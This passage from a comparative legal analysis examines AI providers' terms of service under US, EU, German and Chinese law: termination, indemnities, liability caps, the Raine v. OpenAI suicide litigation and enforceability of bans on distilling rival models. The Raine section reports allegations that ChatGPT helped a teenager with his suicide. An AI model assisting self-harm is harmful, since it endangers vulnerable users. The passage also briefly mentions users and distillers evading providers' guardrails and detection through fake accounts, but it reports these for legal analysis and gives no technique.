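The systems differ most on **termination without notice or reasons**. The annex to the EU directive lists terms that let a business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, except on serious grounds. In July 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied section 307 to Facebook's rules on hate speech. It held that Facebook could ban more speech than the criminal law does, but that its terms on deleting posts and blocking accounts were ineffective. They did not require Facebook to tell users about a deletion at least afterwards, or to warn them before blocking an account, give the reason and consider their reply. Facebook had to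 restore the posts. The ruling may not apply in full to chatbots, because the court gave weight to users' freedom of expression on a public platform, which counts for less in a private conversation.

Without the clause, a provider could still stop serving someone who is trying to build a weapon. German statute lets either party end a continuing contract immediately for a compelling reason, and a breach usually requires a warning first, except in serious cases. In China, a term that lets a provider close a paid account for no reason probably excludes the customer's main right, and the Civil Code requires notice of termination anyway. However, the rules on generative AI require providers to act against unlawful use, so terminating a dangerous user for a stated reason should be legally safe.

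US courts usually accept clauses that let a company ban users for "any reason or no reason". In 2021, a California appeals court relied partly on such a clause when it rejected a suit by Meghan Murphy, a writer whom Twitter had banned. But such a clause can also lead a court to refuse to enforce another part of the contract. In *Bragg v. Linden Research* (2007), the operator of the virtual world Second Life had frozen a user's account. The court refused to enforce the operator's arbitration clause, partly because the operator could freeze accounts on its own suspicion while users had to take every complaint to expensive arbitration.

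An **indemnity** is a promise to cover someone else's losses, and a provider can use one to recover money from a user who breaks a usage restriction. Penalty clauses, which fix the sum in advance, fall under separate rules. German law normally makes people pay damages only if they were at fault, and a standard term that removes this requirement is generally ineffective, even between businesses. A clause that makes consumers pay for any loss connected with their use of the service would almost certainly fail this test. It would also be ineffective in China, because it would "unreasonably" increase the consumer's liability. In both countries, a user who deliberately broke a weapons ban would still owe ordinary damages for breach, so the provider would lose only the additional liability the clause created. California courts generally enforce clearly worded indemnities, but they could reasonably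 find it unconscionable to make a $20-a-month subscriber pay a large company's legal bills.

### One-sided terms in 86 products

Most AI providers use these clauses. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026), the first large survey of such contracts, covers 86 products. The two American law professors drew them from a venture-capital firm's ranking of the 50 most visited generative AI websites and a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to follow. They excluded products that relied mainly on private contracts or raised different copyright issues. Their assistants downloaded the terms, and every document the terms incorporated, between January and May 2025. At least two assistants coded each set of terms by hand, and the professors resolved the differences.

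The terms of 75 of the 86 products required users to indemnify the provider. In 64 of those, a breach of the terms could trigger the duty, and in 60, merely using the service could. Ten listed the AI's own output as a trigger. Only two providers, Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot, promised in some circumstances to cover users against copyright claims over outputs. The professors accept that a user who deliberately evades a provider's guardrails may deserve to bear the loss. They object to clauses that also apply to ordinary users, who can't predict when a model will produce something that infringes copyright.

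The terms also limited what users could claim from providers. About 85 percent purported to exclude negligence claims, 98 percent excluded or limited warranties, and 84 percent fixed or capped damages. Among those that used only a fixed sum, the amounts ranged from $50 to $500. In 88 percent, the provider could change the terms unilaterally. Arbitration clauses appeared in 55 percent of the sample, compared with 66 percent in Boyack's survey of online firms in other industries.

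The survey counted clauses without testing whether courts would enforce them, and some providers have changed their terms since early 2025. It did not cover bans on weapons help or on training rival models. Even so, it shows that providers have done far more to limit their own liability than a safety tool would require, such as capping damages at $50, which a weapons ban does not need in order to work.

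Newman and Sawicki want lawmakers to void some of the one-sided terms and to penalize companies that use many of them, because a void term can still frighten users who don't know it is void. *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework*, a summary by Equitable Growth, the think tank that published their paper, adds that they would make firms, not individual users, liable for infringement. EU law has made unfair terms void for three decades, and the directive's bar on rewriting such terms is a mild version of the penalty they propose.

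### Terms as a shield: *Raine v. OpenAI*

A provider can also use its terms to defend itself when someone sues over harm. This is easier than enforcing them, because the provider does not have to find the user, obtain an order or collect money.

OpenAI relied on its terms in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents brought seven claims in *Raine v. OpenAI*, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, but none for breach of contract. In November 2025, OpenAI answered that the harm resulted from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as Lawler (2025) reported in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*. The company pointed to terms that barred teenagers from using the service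 without a parent's consent and prohibited anyone from bypassing its protective measures or using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. According to Malik, in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, it also cited limited liability and argued that Adam had ignored repeated suggestions to seek help.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing. He said OpenAI had not addressed the family's claims that it rushed the GPT-4o model to market and that the model helped Adam with his suicide. He also objected that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as it was designed to work.

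OpenAI's defence has several weak points under California law. A minor can cancel most contracts, and if the minor dies, the heirs or personal representative can. Manufacturers cannot use contract disclaimers to escape strict liability (liability that does not depend on negligence) for injuries to consumers. Misuse is a complete defence to such a claim only if it was not reasonably foreseeable, and a company that prohibits using its product for self-harm has plainly considered that possibility. A jury could still find that Adam's conduct contributed to the harm and reduce the damages. Futurism quotes OpenAI's filing as arguing that his misuse caused the harm "in whole or in part", which leaves room for that result.

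The contract would help OpenAI even less in Europe or China. Terms that exclude liability for death or personal injury are on the EU directive's list. German law voids them in consumer contracts if the business was negligent, and China's Civil Code voids them in all contracts. The EU's new product liability rules expressly cover software and are due to apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Contracts cannot exclude liability under these rules, but a court can still reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault.

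No American court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's terms defence yet. In San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy's February 3 order coordinated the Raines' suit with eleven others, over the Raines' objection, and paused them all until a new judge took over. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen suits by late July and said the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated suits on December 1.

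If the defence succeeds, providers will have a reason to write broad bans even if they never enforce them. If it fails, a plaintiff could cite a ban that the provider did little to enforce as evidence that the company knew of the danger and relied on a document that almost nobody reads.

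## Bans on training rival models under US law

US fairness rules pose little threat to a ban on training rival models, but federal copyright law could make it unenforceable. Copyright law overrides some state-law claims, and breach of contract is a state-law claim. A company that distils a provider's model can therefore admit that it accepted the provider's terms and broke them, and still argue that no court may enforce the ban. US courts do not appear to have decided this argument for AI outputs. The closest rulings concern phone listings, song lyrics and social media posts.

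### What a provider owns

Copyright would suit providers better than contract, because it binds people who never agreed to their terms, but providers probably have no copyright in what their models write. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office stated that it registers only material with a human author, and that someone who merely types a prompt usually doesn't control the result closely enough to qualify. It gave the example of a request for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, where the model determines the rhymes and the words. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a copyrighted work needs a human author. A user who heavily reworks an answer can own the copyright in what he adds, but the provider contributed neither the prompt nor the edits.

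A provider's terms usually transfer to the user any rights the provider has in the model's answers. Anthropic's May 2024 consumer terms made that transfer depend on the user's compliance, so a user who trained a rival model on the answers might never have received the rights. That condition would support an infringement suit if copyright protected the answers, but would have no effect otherwise.

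Henderson and Lemley think that weights probably lack copyright too. An automated process sets the numbers, and the Copyright Act denies protection to any "procedure, process, system, method of operation". Copyright does protect object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, even though hardly anyone can read it. They distinguish the two because object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes weights. Whether weights have copyright matters most for downloadable models such as Llama 2, whose licence forbade using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta lifted that ban in Llama 3.1.

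A company that distills a model through an API never accesses the weights, so a provider suing it for copyright infringement would have to argue that each answer adapts the weights as a film adapts a novel. Variant's *License to Distill*, an analysis by an investment firm that favors distillation as a check on the leading labs, expects this argument to fail. Claiming copyright in the selection of training data is no easier, because taking nearly everything on the internet is not a creative selection. Providers also have a reason to avoid that claim. Authors suing them already argue that the models are copies or adaptations of their books, and calling a model a compilation of its training data would support that argument.

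### How copyright law displaces a contract claim

Preemption takes two forms here. Express preemption comes from section 301(a) of the Copyright Act, which defeats a state-law claim if two conditions hold:

- The claim concerns a work within the subject matter of copyright, meaning a type of work that the Act covers, such as writing, music or pictures.
- The right claimed is equivalent to one of the exclusive rights in section 106, which are the rights to reproduce, adapt, distribute, perform and display a work.

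The subject-matter condition in section 301 covers more than copyright protects. Text too unoriginal for copyright usually still meets the condition, because Congress meant to leave such text free for everyone, and states could otherwise restrict its use. A provider therefore can't avoid section 301 just because AI outputs lack copyright.

To decide whether a claim is equivalent to copyright infringement, courts look for an "extra element", something the plaintiff must prove beyond copying that makes the claim qualitatively different. Breach of confidence has one, because the plaintiff must prove a duty of secrecy. A requirement to prove knowledge or intent is not enough, because the claim is still only about copying. Judges disagree about whether a customer's promise in a contract counts as the extra element.

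Conflict preemption can bar a state-law contract claim that passes the section 301 test. A judge asks whether enforcing the claim would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve, and has no fixed list of criteria like section 301's.

### From phone listings to social media posts

*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) concerned a database compiled from more than 3,000 telephone directories, which ProCD sold on disc to consumers at a lower price than to businesses. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version, whose licence barred commercial use, and sold access to the listings online. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, assumed that the listings had no copyright and enforced the licence anyway. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that copyright restricts everyone while a contract restricts only its parties, so the licence would not bind a stranger who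 found the disc in the street. On that view, the promise is nearly always an extra element that saves a contract claim from preemption by the Copyright Act. Easterbrook did not discuss conflict preemption, although the parties had briefed it.

Many courts followed him. In 2017 Guy Rub, an American law professor, counted the Fifth, Seventh, Ninth, Eleventh and Federal Circuits as taking this view. The Sixth Circuit had disagreed in 2001, writing that a promise merely not to reproduce or display a work adds nothing to copyright, though a promise to pay for using it does.

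The Second Circuit's *ML Genius Holdings LLC v. Google LLC* (2022) went against the *ProCD* approach. Fans transcribe song lyrics on the Genius website, which displays them under licences from music publishers. Genius alleged that LyricFind copied its transcriptions and licensed them to Google, which showed them in search results and drew visitors away from Genius. Since Genius did not own the lyrics, it sued for breach of its terms, which forbade copying, and for unfair competition.

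The judges held that copyright law preempted both claims because Genius wanted to control the reproduction of text, which copyright already governs. Neither the users' agreement to the terms nor the fact that the terms bound only those users changed the nature of the contract claim. Genius argued that its transcriptions were too unoriginal for copyright, but the court held that this made no difference. Genius also complained of deception, but it alleged only that the defendants hid their copying afterwards. They had not obtained the lyrics by deception, since they took them from a public website.

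The decision has limited authority because it is a summary order, which sets no precedent, and the judges confined it to the facts Genius had pleaded. Genius petitioned the Supreme Court, which asked for the government's views and then declined to hear the case, according to the docket on Certpool, a site that tracks such petitions. The refusal left the disagreement between the circuits in place.

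Rub (2023), in *Copyright and Copying Rights*, argues that the Second Circuit was wrong to treat copyright as the only law that may regulate copying. In his view, that conflicts with the Copyright Act's text and history and with the proper relationship between federal intellectual property law and state commercial law. He still thinks some contracts about copying should not be enforced, and he prefers to ask whether a contract undercuts federal policy. He welcomed a 2024 ruling that took this approach.

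That ruling was *X v. Bright Data*. Bright Data, which had beaten Meta in the same federal court four months earlier, scraped public posts from X and sold the data. X sued for breach of contract and several other wrongs under state law. Judge William Alsup held that copyright law preempted X's claims over scraping and selling the data, for three reasons:

- Users give X only a non-exclusive licence to their posts, so X has no right to stop others from copying them, and it was trying to acquire that right through its terms.
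- The terms would cancel fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission, for anyone who had accepted them.
- The terms would also fence in material that Congress left free, such as user names and counts of likes.

Alsup distinguished a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties from "a massive regime of adhesive terms" imposed on hundreds of millions of people. He added that copyright law would not override privacy laws, because it isn't concerned with privacy, but that X wanted to sell the data itself. According to *Blockbuster Ruling*, a commentary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he also relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit warning that letting platforms decide who may collect public data risks creating "information monopolies".

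*District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024), a note by the law firm Skadden, describes Judge Alsup's approach to preemption in X Corp. v. Bright Data as broader than the usual extra-element test. Rub points out in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, on Eric Goldman's blog, that the approach also let Alsup avoid a line of Ninth Circuit cases rejecting express preemption of contract claims. But a ruling by a trial judge in the Northern District of California doesn't bind other judges, and this one dealt only with data that X had already made public. A provider's answer to one paying customer is not public in that sense.

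### Reddit's suit against Anthropic

In June 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued Anthropic in California state court for scraping users' posts to train Claude. It alleged breach of contract, unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit unfairly gained at someone else's expense), trespass, interference with contract and unfair competition. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were really copyright claims. On March 30, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026), Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court.

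She accepted that the posts fall within the subject matter of copyright, but she found an extra element in every claim. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) quotes her list: contractual limits on the "method and purpose of access", technical trespass and strain on the servers, interference with privacy promises to users, and false statements by Anthropic. On the false statements, Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* explains that Reddit alleged Anthropic publicly claimed to respect robots.txt files, which tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone, while ignoring Reddit's.

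AI providers could rely on the word "purpose", because a training ban restricts the purpose for which a customer may use an answer. Thompson also treated Reddit's ban on commercial scraping as going beyond copyright. But she considered it together with rules on how visitors could connect and rules protecting Reddit's servers, so her order doesn't establish that a limit on purpose is enough by itself to go beyond copyright.

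The order also settles less than a ruling on the merits would. Preemption is normally a defence, and a federal defence doesn't entitle a defendant to move a case out of state court, so Anthropic had to show that copyright law had displaced Reddit's claims so completely that they counted as federal from the start. Thompson decided that question on Reddit's unproven allegations, and her answer determined only which court would hear the case. A defendant generally cannot appeal such an order, but it can raise preemption again as an ordinary defence. Anthropic did so on August 12 before Judge Harold Kahn in San Francisco, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, reported that Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument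 but gave no sign of how he would rule. A Reddit victory on privacy would do little to help AI providers enforce their training bans, which don't protect anyone's privacy.

A New York federal court has since disagreed with part of the California court's analysis in a case about similar conduct. Reddit sued SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool, and the AI search company Perplexity for getting around Google's bot defences to collect Reddit posts from search results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the judge held the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims preempted, because getting around the defences did not make them different enough from copying claims. In California, Reddit's unjust enrichment claim had survived because it involved bypassed safeguards. Reddit brought no contract claim in New York, but a distiller sued there would cite the ruling.

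Anthropic's business gives it reason to hope that other courts reject its argument against Reddit. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* reported that Anthropic told the federal court there was "no qualitative difference" between Reddit's claims and copyright claims. If Anthropic sued a distiller for breaking its training ban, the distiller would quote that statement. Anthropic could legally change its position, and it could point to real differences, because Reddit's posts are public and other people wrote them, while Claude produces its answers for a customer with an account. A win in state court would make the change more awkward, because courts are much less tolerant of a party that abandons an argument after winning with it.

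### Henderson and Lemley's argument, premise by premise

Henderson and Lemley conclude that bans on training rival models are the usage restrictions most likely to fail. A weapons ban is more likely to hold up because it concerns harms that copyright law does not address. Their argument depends on five premises, each open to an objection.

1. *Providers own no rights in the outputs.* This is the firmest premise, and the best objection turns it around. If an answer has no human author, it may not be a "work of authorship" at all, and section 301 may not reach it. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned this way about ideas in *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* (2004). Henderson and Lemley hope that courts will ignore that case as an outlier. A judge following the Second Circuit would probably classify an answer as a literary work, whatever produced it.

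2. *A training ban does the same job as copyright.* Henderson and Lemley consider distillation almost identical to *ML Genius*, because a company that doesn't own a text is using its terms to control copies and products derived from them. However, Genius was trying to stop others from republishing its text. OpenAI lets its customers copy and publish their answers, and bans certain later uses. Copyright has never allowed an author to stop readers from learning from a book and competing with him. A distiller could answer that it has to copy the answers into a dataset before it can train on them. This objection is probably the providers' best argument under section 301.

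3. *The customer's promise does not rescue the claim.* *ProCD* is the obvious objection, and the Ninth Circuit, whose law matters most to Californian companies, has mostly sided with it. Opponents of the bans reply that terms everyone must accept work like a right against the whole world. They don't quite, because someone who finds the answers on a public website has promised nothing. The gap that makes a training ban a leaky safeguard also makes it look less like copyright.

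4. *Enforcing the ban would obstruct the purposes of Congress.* Henderson and Lemley argue that a training ban meets every point of Alsup's reasoning, since it extends control over uncopyrightable text, overrides what users were told about owning their outputs, and cancels fair use. A provider could answer that X fenced in posts that already existed, whereas a model's answer would not exist unless the provider had generated it. Congress has also never clearly forbidden contracts that waive fair use. Hansen, Xu and Samberg, in *Contractual Override*, criticize American law for lacking the express protections that some other countries have. A judge therefore has to infer the prohibition from the Act as a whole, and judges will differ.

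5. *Providers rely on fair use themselves.* They train on other people's work without permission and then forbid others to train on theirs. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge accepted fair use as a defence for the training itself, and Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. The asymmetry is embarrassing, but hypocrisy is not a ground of preemption. Fair use excuses copying without permission, and it doesn't obviously release someone from a promise.

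Henderson and Lemley also believe that enforcing these bans would be bad policy because it would protect the largest developers from competition. The best counterargument is that distillation lets a rival benefit from expensive research for the price of some API calls. But a provider could also recover its research costs by selling the right to train on its outputs at a higher price. Courts usually enforce promises to pay for using a work, even where they hold that promises not to copy it are preempted. Alsup's reasoning makes it less certain that they would enforce this one, because he counted X's wish to be paid against the company.

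### Antitrust and reverse engineering

American antitrust law generally lets a company choose its customers. When LinkedIn blocked the data company hiQ from scraping public profiles, a federal judge rejected hiQ's claims that LinkedIn had illegally refused to deal with it and had denied it an essential facility. If OpenAI closed a competitor's account, the competitor would likewise have a weak antitrust case.

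Selling to a competitor on condition that it doesn't compete is riskier, because the condition is an agreement and courts examine agreements more closely under antitrust law. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a judge refused to dismiss a complaint alleging that LinkedIn gave better API access to companies that signed non-competition agreements. Training bans resemble that practice and are common among the leading providers. A distiller challenging a ban would still have to prove harm to competition in a defined market, which is hard when several large developers compete and the licenses of some open-weight models, including Llama 3.1, allow training on their outputs.

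Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful business. Read literally, it could void any promise not to build a competing model. But in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the state's Supreme Court held that judges must weigh the competitive benefits and harms of such restraints between businesses instead of voiding them automatically. The statute therefore lets a distiller make much the same antitrust argument again under state law.

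Another argument against enforcement comes from trade secret law, which protects a company against people who obtain its secrets by improper means, such as theft or deception, but allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made. A contract that forbids reverse engineering would therefore give the company broader protection than trade secret law does. Courts disagree about whether to enforce such clauses. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), the Fifth Circuit refused to enforce a ban on taking software apart because it held that copyright law preempted the state statute authorizing the ban. The Federal Circuit enforced a similar ban in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), and most courts have done the same.

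Henderson and Lemley consider it unclear whether distillation counts as reverse engineering, since a company that trains on a model's answers imitates what the model does without necessarily discovering how it works. Researchers have used API queries to recover the exact values of some layers inside a closed model, which is much closer to reverse engineering. The reverse engineering argument is therefore more useful against clauses that forbid probing a model than against training bans.

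### An honest account and a fraudulent one

Suppose the company in the training example registers under its own name, clicks "I agree" and pays its bills. The provider can prove both the agreement and the breach, so the case depends mainly on preemption. In a federal court in California, the Ninth Circuit's cases favor the provider under section 301, and its main risk is that the judge follows Alsup on conflict preemption. The provider should win somewhat more often than it loses there. Its odds are worse in New York because it would be claiming control over text it doesn't own, as Genius did, although it could argue that banning one use is different from banning copying. Choosing California law in the contract doesn't avoid the problem, since federal preemption overrides the law of every state. The company's antitrust and reverse-engineering arguments could help, but they probably wouldn't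 win the case on their own.

Suppose the provider has banned the company, which returns with hundreds of accounts under invented names and spreads its requests among them to avoid detection. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running large campaigns to extract Claude's capabilities. The provider can now sue for breach of the access clauses instead of relying on the training ban. Those clauses govern how a customer connects, and Thompson treated limits on methods of access, as well as false statements, as extra elements. Even the Second Circuit's reasoning may allow this claim, because the company uses deception to obtain the answers, not to hide the copying afterwards. The company also loses the reverse-engineering argument, which protects only people who acquired the product fairly, and it would struggle to persuade a judge that a rule against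 false names restrains competition.

Variant makes the same distinction and considers providers' claims much stronger against fraudulent accounts than against honest ones. Claims against fraudulent accounts could still fail. A New York judge might extend the *SerpApi* ruling and hold that evading safeguards adds too little to a complaint that is really about copying. The provider must also show a loss caused by the false registration itself, which may be difficult because most of its commercial harm comes from the training. X's contract claim failed partly because of that difference.

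## Bans on training rival models under EU and Chinese law

In the US, a company that trains on a provider's outputs can argue that nobody owns those outputs and that a contract can't restrict their use. In the EU, by contrast, a provider without a property right has more freedom to restrict use by contract. China has no US-style preemption, but its law voids contracts that monopolize technology. No court in the EU or China appears to have ruled on a training ban in an AI provider's terms.

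### The *Ryanair* rule

PR Aviation ran a website where people could compare and book cheap flights, and it charged a commission on bookings. It collected some of its data automatically from Ryanair's site, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated collection for commercial purposes. Ryanair sued in the Netherlands for breach of contract and infringement of its rights in the data. Ryanair lost on appeal, and the Dutch Supreme Court then asked the CJEU how to interpret the EU's 1996 Database Directive.

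The EU's Database Directive protects a database through copyright if the selection or arrangement of its contents is original, and through a separate right if the maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting them. Lawful users of a protected database have some minimum rights that a contract can't remove, such as extracting insubstantial parts. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), PR Aviation claimed the same rights over data that the directive didn't protect. The CJEU held that the directive doesn't apply to an unprotected database, so its owner may limit use by contract, "without prejudice to the applicable national law".

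PR Aviation objected that this left the owner of an unprotected database freer to restrict its customers than the owner of a protected one. The court replied that protection is still worth having because it arises automatically and without a contract. *Ryanair Ltd v. PR Aviation BV*, a commentary on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, treats the answer as obvious, since a directive that doesn't apply can't void a contract term.

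EU law takes the opposite position to American law on preemption. EU directives harmonize the subjects they cover and leave the rest to national law, so the lack of protection removes an obstacle to the contract claim.

AI outputs are probably unprotected, since EU copyright also requires a human author's own intellectual creation. In *欧盟人工智能大模型的知识产权保护路径及中国方案*, a Chinese article on how the EU protects large models, Shao Yongle (邵永乐, 2025) concludes that the models don't qualify for copyright either and that copyright would suit them badly anyway. On that view, a distiller can't use EU copyright law to challenge a training ban.

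*Ryanair* interprets only the Database Directive, so it doesn't establish that training bans are valid, and a model's answers may not even be a "database" under that directive. Whether a ban is valid otherwise depends on national contract law. In Irish law, which OpenAI and Anthropic choose for European business customers, the main obstacle is the doctrine of restraint of trade, under which judges refuse to enforce unreasonable limits on a person's freedom to do business. A training ban is easier to defend than a promise not to compete at all, because it leaves the customer free to build a rival model from other data.

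The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive also leaves room for such terms, because it allows reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product unless the parties have validly agreed otherwise.

### User rights that a contract can't remove

Article 8 of the Software Directive (2009/24) voids any contract term that takes away either of two rights. Article 5(3) lets a person entitled to use a copy of a program observe, study or test how it works to find the ideas and principles behind it. Article 6 lets such a person decompile the program, meaning translate its machine code back into a readable form, when that is indispensable for making another program work with it.

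An API customer doesn't have a copy of the model, because it stays on the provider's servers. Recital 14 of the directive's preamble, as published on EUR-Lex, refers to a person with a right to use a program and doesn't mention a copy, so the customer could argue that having one isn't required. But a judge can use a recital only to help interpret an article, not to extend it beyond its wording.

Article 5(3) would help a distiller little, even one with a copy of the program. It gives a right to study a program to learn how it works, which a licence can't take away, as the CJEU confirmed for licensed copies in *SAS Institute* (2012). But a distiller can train on a model's answers without learning anything about how the model produces them. Article 6 would help even less, because sending prompts isn't decompilation and the article excludes using the information to make a substantially similar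 program. These rights matter more to someone who downloads a model and its software, because a clause forbidding all testing of the software would be void. Whether the weights themselves count as a program is unsettled.

The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/790*, protects researchers more directly. Article 3 lets universities and other research organisations copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining. The directive defines this as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Training a model on a provider's answers arguably fits that definition. Article 7 makes contract terms unenforceable if they conflict with the exceptions in Articles 3, 5 and 6, according to a summary by the Irish business department, DBEI.

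Article 4, the mining exception that companies can use, isn't on that list. Rightholders can opt out of it or restrict it by contract. Margoni and Kretschmer's *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions* also describes only Article 3 as imperative. The company in the training example therefore can't rely on this directive unless it is a genuine research organisation.

A university has a better argument, but Article 3 is only an exception to copyright and database rights. If nobody holds such rights in a model's answers, the university doesn't need the exception, and a training ban doesn't conflict with it. Following the logic of *Ryanair*, the university would be better protected if the provider owned the answers. A judge could avoid this result by reading Article 7 in light of its purpose, which is to let researchers analyse what they can lawfully read. Szkalej (2025) argues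 in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining* that the "lawful access" condition can make Article 3 hard to use or even inoperable. A provider can also end an API customer's access by closing the account.

### Competition law in the EU

Competition law applies in the same way whether a customer uses a model through an API or has a copy of it. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. Accepting standard terms counts as an agreement when the customer is a business. A term that restricts competition under Article 101 is automatically void unless its benefits justify it, and companies can't avoid the rule by choosing Irish or Californian law.

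One company's training ban would probably not restrict competition much, because the customer can buy elsewhere or train on other data. A challenger would have a better argument against the bans collectively. In *Delimitis* (1991), a German case about pubs tied to one brewery, the CJEU held that judges must consider the cumulative effect of similar contracts across a market. Most leading AI providers have training bans, so a challenger could argue that new developers can't train on high-quality answers from any of them. The providers would reply that developers can train on outputs of open-weight models whose licences allow it, and that without the bans they would have less reason to pay for research that rivals can copy cheaply. The case would depend on economic evidence, which a small distiller would find expensive to collect.

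Article 102 prohibits abuse of a dominant position. A provider would first have to be dominant, which is doubtful while several companies sell comparable models. If one were, a 2025 CJEU ruling about Google's Android Auto could help a challenger. The court held that a dominant company may abuse its position by refusing to let a rival's app work with a platform it had opened to outsiders, even if the rival could do business without that access. Providers also open their APIs to outsiders, but a company that distills a model wants material to build a substitute for it, whereas the rival in the Google case wanted its app to work in cars.

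The European Commission is willing to examine API terms that exclude AI rivals. In February 2026, it was considering interim measures against WhatsApp's exclusion of other companies' AI services, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly review by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. That dispute is a weak guide to training bans, because a messaging network used by most of a country's population has no close substitute, and the excluded companies wanted to reach WhatsApp's users rather than train on its content.

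### China: is an API agreement a technology contract?

Article 850 of China's Civil Code voids technology contracts that illegally monopolize technology. The Supreme People's Court's interpretation on technology contracts, issued in 2004 and amended in 2020, lists six forms of illegal monopolization. These include restricting a party from doing new research and development based on the contract's technology, from using its own improvements, or from getting similar or competing technology from other sources. Some forms, such as limits on where a customer buys raw materials, count only if the restriction is unreasonable, but the rule on further research has no such condition.

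A distiller would argue that a training ban is that kind of restriction. The provider could answer that the contract's technology is the model, which the customer never receives, and that training on the model's answers isn't research "on the basis of" the model. The argument would be fairly close if Article 850 applied. The rule about other sources fits less well, because a training ban doesn't stop anyone from buying a competing model.

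The larger doubt is whether an API agreement is a technology contract. The Civil Code defines these as contracts for developing, transferring or licensing technology, or for technical consulting or services. Under the interpretation, a licence must involve a patent, a patent application or a technical secret. An API customer can send requests to a secret model but gets no right to use the secret. A technical service contract must solve a "specific technical problem" that needs specialist knowledge, such as improving a product's structure or cutting its cost. A general-purpose API open to any customer looks more like an ordinary online service.

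Chinese providers describe access to their models as a service. Alibaba Cloud, for example, calls the model access it sells through its Model Studio platform a "model inference service" in its terms. That label doesn't bind a judge, who must classify a contract by the rights and obligations in dispute. If a provider adapted a model to one manufacturer's production line, the agreement could well be a technology contract.

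Article 46 of the interpretation gives distillers another way to challenge a training ban. Where no special law applies, it allows judges in disputes over software development "and other" contracts to refer to the technology-contract rules, so a judge could apply the rule on further research by analogy. The analogy is stronger for a downloaded model, since the customer receives the technology. A training ban in a licence like Llama 2's would therefore be more open to challenge in China than the same ban in API terms.

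If Article 850 did apply, the distiller might even keep its model. When a technology contract is void and the parties can't agree on who owns new technology developed under it, the court may, under the interpretation, award ownership to the party that developed the technology.

### China's Anti-Monopoly Law

China's Anti-Monopoly Law covers API agreements however a court classifies them. Under the State Council Anti-Monopoly Commission's 2019 guidelines on intellectual property, misusing intellectual property rights is not a separate offence, so a challenger must show a monopoly agreement, an abuse of dominance or an anticompetitive merger. Owning intellectual property does not create a presumption of dominance, but the law presumes dominance when one company has at least half of the relevant market.

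That would be hard to show today. Chen Bing and Dong Siyan (陈兵 and 董思琰, 2025), in *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设*, find both low-level competition and structural monopoly in the market for general-purpose models, and recommend a cautious approach that combines existing tools with preventive rules. A customer could still take an antitrust dispute to court despite an arbitration clause, under a 2024 Supreme People's Court interpretation on private antitrust suits.

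### Chinese unfair-competition law and copied models

Chinese providers may not need a contractual ban on training rival models if the Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers distillation. Article 2, its general clause, requires businesses to compete fairly, in good faith and in line with business ethics. Courts apply it to conduct that no specific article covers, and they have used it to protect an AI model.

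In June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, launched an effect that turned users' faces into comic characters in real time. Seven weeks later Yiruike added a very similar effect to its app, B612. Douyin had trained its model on photographs of real people paired with characters drawn by artists. Technical experts found that the structure and data of the two models' convolutional layers (the parts that detect visual features) were highly alike. The resulting pictures even had the same flaws. Yiruike blamed an outside developer but couldn't document independent development. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the appeal judges held in March 2025 that Article 2 protected Douyin's model and that copyright law did not. Yiruike had to pay 1.5 million yuan plus 100,000 yuan in costs, while Douyin had claimed more than 5 million.

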